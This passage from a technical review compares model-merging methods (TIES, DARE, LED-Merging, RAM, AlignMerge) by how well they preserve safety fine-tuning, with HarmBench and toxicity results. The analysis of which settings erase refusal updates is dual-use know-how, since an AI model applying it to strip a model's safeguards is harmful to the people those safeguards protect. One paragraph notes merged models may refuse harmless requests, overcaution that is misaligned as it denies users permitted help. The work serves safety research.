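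Enlarging a safety update can also protect it from quantization, but should leave it just as exposed to trimming. Suppose a developer triples every change in a vector that contains only safety changes. With a grid step of 0.01, a change of 0.001 grows to 0.003, and its chance of surviving rounding rises from 10% to 30%. For an output that depends on 900 such changes, the relative error falls from 10% to 5%. Trimming would still delete the same entries. Magnitude pruning would also remove nearly the same weights as before, because the pre-trained values account for most of each weight's size.

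The order of operations matters when someone merges a model and then quantizes it, as hobbyists may do to fit it on a home computer. At a drop rate of 90%, DARE scales a surviving change of 0.001 up to 0.01. That is a full grid step in this example, so rounding would not remove the change if the merge adds it at full strength. TIES keeps a surviving change at its original size unless another model's change affects the average, so rounding could still remove it. A TIES merge might therefore lose some small changes to trimming and more to rounding.

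No published study appears to have tested merging and compression on the same safety update. Chhabra and Khalili pruned and quantized the same two chat models but did not merge them, and the merging studies did not quantize theirs. It is therefore unknown whether the safety updates that fail under 4-bit rounding are the ones that trimming would remove.

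## Which selection rules protect safety better than magnitude?

TIES ranks weight changes by size, but a change's effect on refusals also depends on how sensitive the model is to that weight. Newer merging methods estimate this sensitivity or check whether other models changed the same weight. One of them, LED-Merging, produced models that refused far more harmful requests than TIES merges of the same models. Much of that gain depended on removing overlaps between the models, and mathematics performance fell sharply.

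### How LED-Merging selects changes

Ma, Liu and colleagues designed LED-Merging ("location, election and disjoint merging") for merges with a raw reference model (case B). It has three steps:

1. **Location.** Score every weight θ on a set of example questions and answers, using safety examples for the chat model and mathematics or coding examples for the specialists. Do this in both the fine-tuned model and the reference model, and mark the highest-scoring share of weights in each.
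2. **Election.** Keep a weight change only if the weight is among the marked ones in both models.
3. **Disjoint merging.** If a weight passes the election for more than one source model, discard all the changes to it. Scale the remaining changes and add them to the reference model.

The score is the size of the weight times the gradient of the loss, averaged over the examples. Wei and colleagues used the same score to find safety-critical weights.

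A weight that matters for refusals but not for mathematics receives the chat model's change, however small. A weight that matters for both receives neither change and keeps its raw pre-trained value, so the last step deletes safety changes as well as skill changes. (The printed formula for this step removes nothing when there are only two models, but the description and the results make the intention clear.)

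LED-Merging scores a weight by multiplying its whole value, rather than the change training made to it, by the slope of the loss. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a slope of 1 and training moved it by 0.001. It scores 0.5, although undoing the change would shift the loss by only about 0.001. Another weight has a slope of 20, and training moved it from zero to 0.002. It scores 0.04, and undoing its change would shift the loss by about 0.04. LED-Merging would rank the first weight higher, even though undoing the second weight's change would affect the loss about forty times as much. The score accounts for slope, which ranking by size ignores, but it can overrate large weights that training barely changed.

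### Safer merges, weaker mathematics

The table shows the five merges that included a mathematics model. The HarmBench figures are attack success rates in percent, and the mathematics figures are scores on grade-school problems.

| Source models | HarmBench: chat model alone | HarmBench: LED merge | Mathematics: chat model alone | Mathematics: specialist alone | Mathematics: LED merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
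| Llama 3 8B, chat + mathematics | 21.50 | 21.00 | 81.05 | 79.00 | 49.89 |
| Llama 3 8B, all three | 21.50 | 20.75 | 81.05 | 79.00 | 52.39 |
| Mistral 7B, chat + mathematics | 54.75 | 16.00 | 50.19 | 75.36 | 50.34 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat + mathematics | 28.25 | 13.75 | 52.16 | 64.22 | 43.97 |
| Llama 2 13B, all three | 28.25 | 4.00 | 52.16 | 64.22 | 46.40 |

Every merge was at least slightly safer than the chat model it came from, and the Mistral and Llama 2 merges were much safer. But none did meaningfully better on this mathematics test. The Mistral merge scored 0.15 points more than the chat model, and the other four scored well below it. The Mistral merge did improve on harder competition problems, from 9.74 to 14.20.

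The abstract reports that LED-Merging preserves 95% of skill, but in the results section the three-model Llama 3 merge keeps 66.3% of the specialist's mathematics score (52.39 against 79.00). Other methods also lost a lot of mathematical skill on Llama 3, but on Mistral and Llama 2, Task Arithmetic scored 11 to 18 points higher than LED-Merging.

Merging preserved coding ability better. The Llama 3 merge of the chat and coding models complied with 14.75% of HarmBench requests and scored 47.2 on short Python programs, above the coding model's 33.60. The chat model scored 1.00 on that test, which suggests that the scoring didn't accept the format of its answers. The matching Llama 2 merge also outscored both its source models on this test, but it scored 15.85 on a second coding test, where they scored 26.22 and 22.56.

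A model merged with LED-Merging can refuse more than the chat model itself, even though it keeps only some of the chat model's changes. LED-Merging selects those changes with safety examples, so it may keep the ones that support refusal and discard many that support helpfulness. The merged model might then refuse harmless requests too, but HarmBench and SORRY-Bench can't measure this because they contain only harmful requests.

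### Is ranking by magnitude the cause?

Ma, Liu and colleagues blame the loss of safety in ordinary merges on both selection by magnitude and interference between tasks. They tested variations of their method on the Mistral merge.

| Version of LED-Merging | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16.00 | 24.22 | 50.34 |
| Overlaps left in | 63.00 | 85.33 | 72.93 |
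| Weights important only in the fine-tuned model | 58.00 | 83.77 | 54.13 |
| Weights important only in the reference model | 35.25 | 47.33 | 50.64 |
| Wanda's score instead of weight times slope | Model damaged | Model damaged | 39.58 |
| Random selection | Model damaged | Model damaged | 25.58 |

Leaving the overlaps in raised the HarmBench attack success rate from 16% to 63%, the largest effect in the table. This is good evidence that safety depends on how the merge handles the shared weights.

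The claim about magnitude is untested, because no row reports a merge that selects changes by magnitude and the appendices don't add one. Wanda comes closest because its score includes the size of a weight, but it ranks whole weights rather than changes. The Wanda merge was also too damaged for a meaningful safety test.

Selecting weights by importance was not enough to protect refusals in one merge. The LED version with overlaps left in selects weights by importance in both models, but it was no safer than the TIES merge of the same two models, whose rates were 62.00% and 79.78%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because the LED version also kept much more of the mathematics skill, and a stronger mathematics update may do more damage to safety.

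The same problem weakens the evidence about interference. Removing overlaps lowered the mathematics score by 22.6 points, so part of the safety gain may have come simply from deleting a large share of the mathematics update. Deleting an equal number of mathematics changes at random would have tested this. Another useful test would be to keep the safety change at each shared weight and drop only the skill change.

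The choice of weights did matter once overlaps were removed. Keeping changes only to weights important in both models gave a HarmBench rate of 16%, compared with 58% for weights important only in the fine-tuned model. Mathematics scores were similar. These versions probably kept different numbers of changes, so better selection may not explain the whole gap.

Ma, Liu and colleagues also found that the top 20% of safety weights and the top 20% of skill weights in Llama 3 overlap substantially, especially in the attention layers. Some of this overlap comes from the score, which multiplies each slope by the weight itself, so large weights tend to rank highly for every task. Even when a weight is important for both tasks, the two changes to it may have the same sign and therefore not conflict.

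### A rule that still favours large changes

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*, present a method called SCF-RKL, which needs no example data. It treats one of the two source models as the reference and copies selected weights from the other. The score for each weight is

score = |τ| · D

where D measures how much the weights in the same row differ between the two models. To calculate D, they convert each row of weights into a probability distribution and take the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. SCF-RKL copies the weights whose scores are far above the median, usually 5 to 15% of each layer.

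All the weights in a row share the same D, so the ranking within a row depends only on the size of the change. Rows with large changes also tend to have a large D, so SCF-RKL probably favours large changes even more than TIES does.

Selecting large changes still produced a safe model when Lin and colleagues merged a 32B reasoning model with a safety-trained model from the same family. The merged model beat both on all seven safety benchmarks. Resetting single layers to the reference model's weights usually lowered the safety scores, so the improvement was spread over many layers. This fits poorly with the idea that selecting large changes necessarily destroys safety. But if the safety-trained model served as the reference, most of its safety update was never at risk of removal.

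They compared the safety of this merge only with that of its two source models, not with that of TIES or DARE merges. In the skill tests, some 14B and 32B models produced by Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE repeated themselves in nearly every answer to grade-school math problems.

### RAM: keep what only one model changed

Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM) ignores both size and slope for weight changes above a small threshold. Yuan, Shi and colleagues published it in January 2026 for models trained by reinforcement learning, whose updates are often sparse. Their three main agents all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

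| Agent | Weights changed | Share of those weights that no other agent changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Tool use | 46.2% | 40.8% |
| Long-context memory | 54.3% | 47.5% |

When only one of three models changes a weight, averaging divides that change by three, even though no other change competes with it. Yuan, Shi and colleagues call this signal dilution. To test its effect, they added only one agent's unshared changes to the reference model. This improved that agent's skill and did almost no harm to the others. When they divided the same changes by three, much of the improvement disappeared.

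RAM treats a difference of 0.00001 or less as no change. If only one model changed a weight, RAM keeps that change at full size. If two or more did, it averages their changes. A variant called RAM+ also enlarges the unshared changes, to make up for what averaging takes from the shared ones:

enlargement = 1 + 0.1 · min(ρ, 2)

Here ρ is the number of weights an agent shares with others divided by the number it alone changed. For the coding agent, ρ is about 15, so the cap applies and RAM+ multiplies its unshared changes by 1.2. For the memory agent, ρ is about 1.1 and the factor is 1.11.

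TIES avoids some of this dilution because it leaves zeros out of its average. Yuan, Shi and colleagues argue that dilution returns when the density is higher than the share of real changes. At a density of 20%, TIES would keep the coding agent's real changes, which cover 3.2% of the weights, and fill the rest of the quota with tiny ones. If a safety model changed a weight by −0.001 and the coding agent changed it by −0.000004, TIES would average the two and roughly halve the safety change, while RAM would ignore the tiny change and keep the full safety change. If the tiny change had the opposite sign, TIES would discard it in the sign election and the safety change would stay intact.

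The next table gives average scores on 12 tests of coding, tool use and memory, along with strict scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The IFEval scores come from a separate merge of three agents trained from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Model | Agent tests, Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction following, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 48.70 | 63.31 |
| Task Arithmetic | 58.28 | 61.87 |
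| TIES | 60.02 | 58.87 |
| DARE with Task Arithmetic | 63.33 | 54.20 |
| DARE-TIES | 62.47 | 53.48 |
| RAM | 64.82 | 61.39 |
| RAM+ | 66.55 | 61.27 |

RAM did best on the agent tests, but its lead over DARE is small, and a single answer changes the score by about four points on one of the 12 tests and about six on another. DARE's strong result also counts somewhat against the argument that random dropping is especially risky for sparse updates.

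None of these tests measured refusals. The closest measure was instruction following, which, like refusal in case A, was already in the reference model. On Llama, instruction following fell by 4.4 points with TIES and 9.8 with DARE-TIES, but only 1.4 with Task Arithmetic. On Qwen, it did not fall with any method. So a behaviour can weaken even when trimming cannot remove the update that produced it, although separate tuning of the scaling factor may explain part of the difference.

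RAM's main advantage for safety is that it would keep a small change to a weight involved in refusal, as long as no skill model changed the same weight. This would suit a sparse safety update from reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning changes most weights, so if both the safety model and the skill model were trained that way, nearly all their changes would overlap and RAM would do little more than average them.

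### AlignMerge: limit movement in sensitive directions

*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) proposes AlignMerge, which limits how far a merge may move the reference model in directions that affect safety. A direction is a combination of changes to many weights, so the method can protect small changes that matter only together.

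To find these directions, they use the Fisher information matrix. Let g be the list of slopes of the loss for one safety example. The matrix is

F = average of g · gᵀ

For a small movement δ of the weights, δᵀFδ is the average squared change in the loss that the slopes predict. AlignMerge keeps the few directions in which this value is largest and chooses the merged change δ that minimizes the sum of three costs:

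- the distance between δ and the source models' task vectors
- the movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by F
- a penalty if an alignment score falls below a chosen minimum

With the first cost alone, the answer is a weighted average of the task vectors. An invented example shows what the second cost adds. Suppose the average would move the model by 1 in some direction, and the safety cost of a movement δ is 4δ². Minimizing

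(δ − 1)² + 4δ²

gives δ = 0.2, so AlignMerge keeps a fifth of the movement. In a direction with no safety cost, it would keep all of it. TIES would treat the two movements alike if the individual weight changes were equally large.

The second cost also discourages movements that would make the model safer. It therefore suits a reference model that is already fairly safe, as in case A. Roy and colleagues used an instruction-tuned reference and merged a safety-trained model with specialists. These are their results for Llama 3 8B:

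| Model | Toxicity rate | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 18.4% | 78.2 |
| Safety-trained model | 6.1% | 74.6 |
| Task Arithmetic | 21.9% | 82.7 |
| TIES | 17.6% | 81.5 |
| SafeMerge | 11.8% | 80.9 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 82.0 |
| AlignMerge without the cost on sensitive directions | 14.7% | 82.6 |
| AlignMerge without the minimum alignment score | 13.9% | 82.3 |

For each layer, SafeMerge keeps the skill update if it points in roughly the same direction as the safety update, and otherwise uses the safety update.

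AlignMerge came close to the safety-trained model's toxicity rate with almost no loss of skill, and both safety terms contributed. TIES was safer than Task Arithmetic, as in the other merges that included a separate safety model. But a low toxicity rate doesn't show that a model refuses harmful requests, because it can give polite instructions for a crime. AlignMerge also uses safety examples to construct the merge, while TIES uses none, so AlignMerge's advantage can't be attributed to not selecting by magnitude.

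### Simpler adjustments to TIES

Someone who wants to keep using TIES can change its settings to favour safety. The way TIES works suggests four adjustments, but there is little evidence on how any of them affects refusals.

The most obvious rule is to use a higher density for the safety vector. TIES trims each vector separately, so the skill vector can stay at 20%. The table gives the share of safety changes that would survive both trimming and sign election if safety lost every conflict. It is an original calculation for two models, assuming that positions and signs are independent.

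| Safety density | Skill density | Safety changes that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 18% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 20% | 81% |

The last setting protects the most safety changes, but it weakens the skill. About 45% of the surviving skill changes would be averaged with a safety change of the same sign, which nearly halves a large skill change when the safety change is tiny.

None of the refusal comparisons of TIES varied the safety density on its own. The closest evidence, from LED-Merging on Mistral, suggests that raising it could weaken safety. Ma, Liu and colleagues got their lowest attack success rate, 7.75%, when they marked only a tenth of the chat model's weights as important, and rates above 25% when they marked half or more. But they selected weights by importance and also kept the mathematics model's share low in the safest settings, so these results don't rule out that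 a higher safety density would help TIES.

Using a safety-trained reference model puts the safety update beyond the reach of trimming. Ma, Shi and colleagues measured refusals in merges of this kind, but did not repeat the merges with a raw reference, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The specialists must also descend from that reference. If a user adds two mathematics and coding models, M₁ and M₂, to a chat model C at full strength, and both came directly from the raw model, the result is

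C + (M₁ − C) + (M₂ − C) = M₁ + M₂ − C

The merge then subtracts chat training twice after including it once, which could leave the model less safe than the raw one.

Equalising the vectors' lengths would help a short safety vector in the sign election, but not in trimming. Yoshida and colleagues tested the idea only on image classification, and Choudhary and colleagues left testing it with safety skills to future work. A user who shrinks the skill vector and then raises λ to restore the skill also enlarges the safety update, which might make the model refuse too much.

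The last adjustment, voting by count, could protect a safety change that several source models share, but none of the refusal comparisons reports using it.
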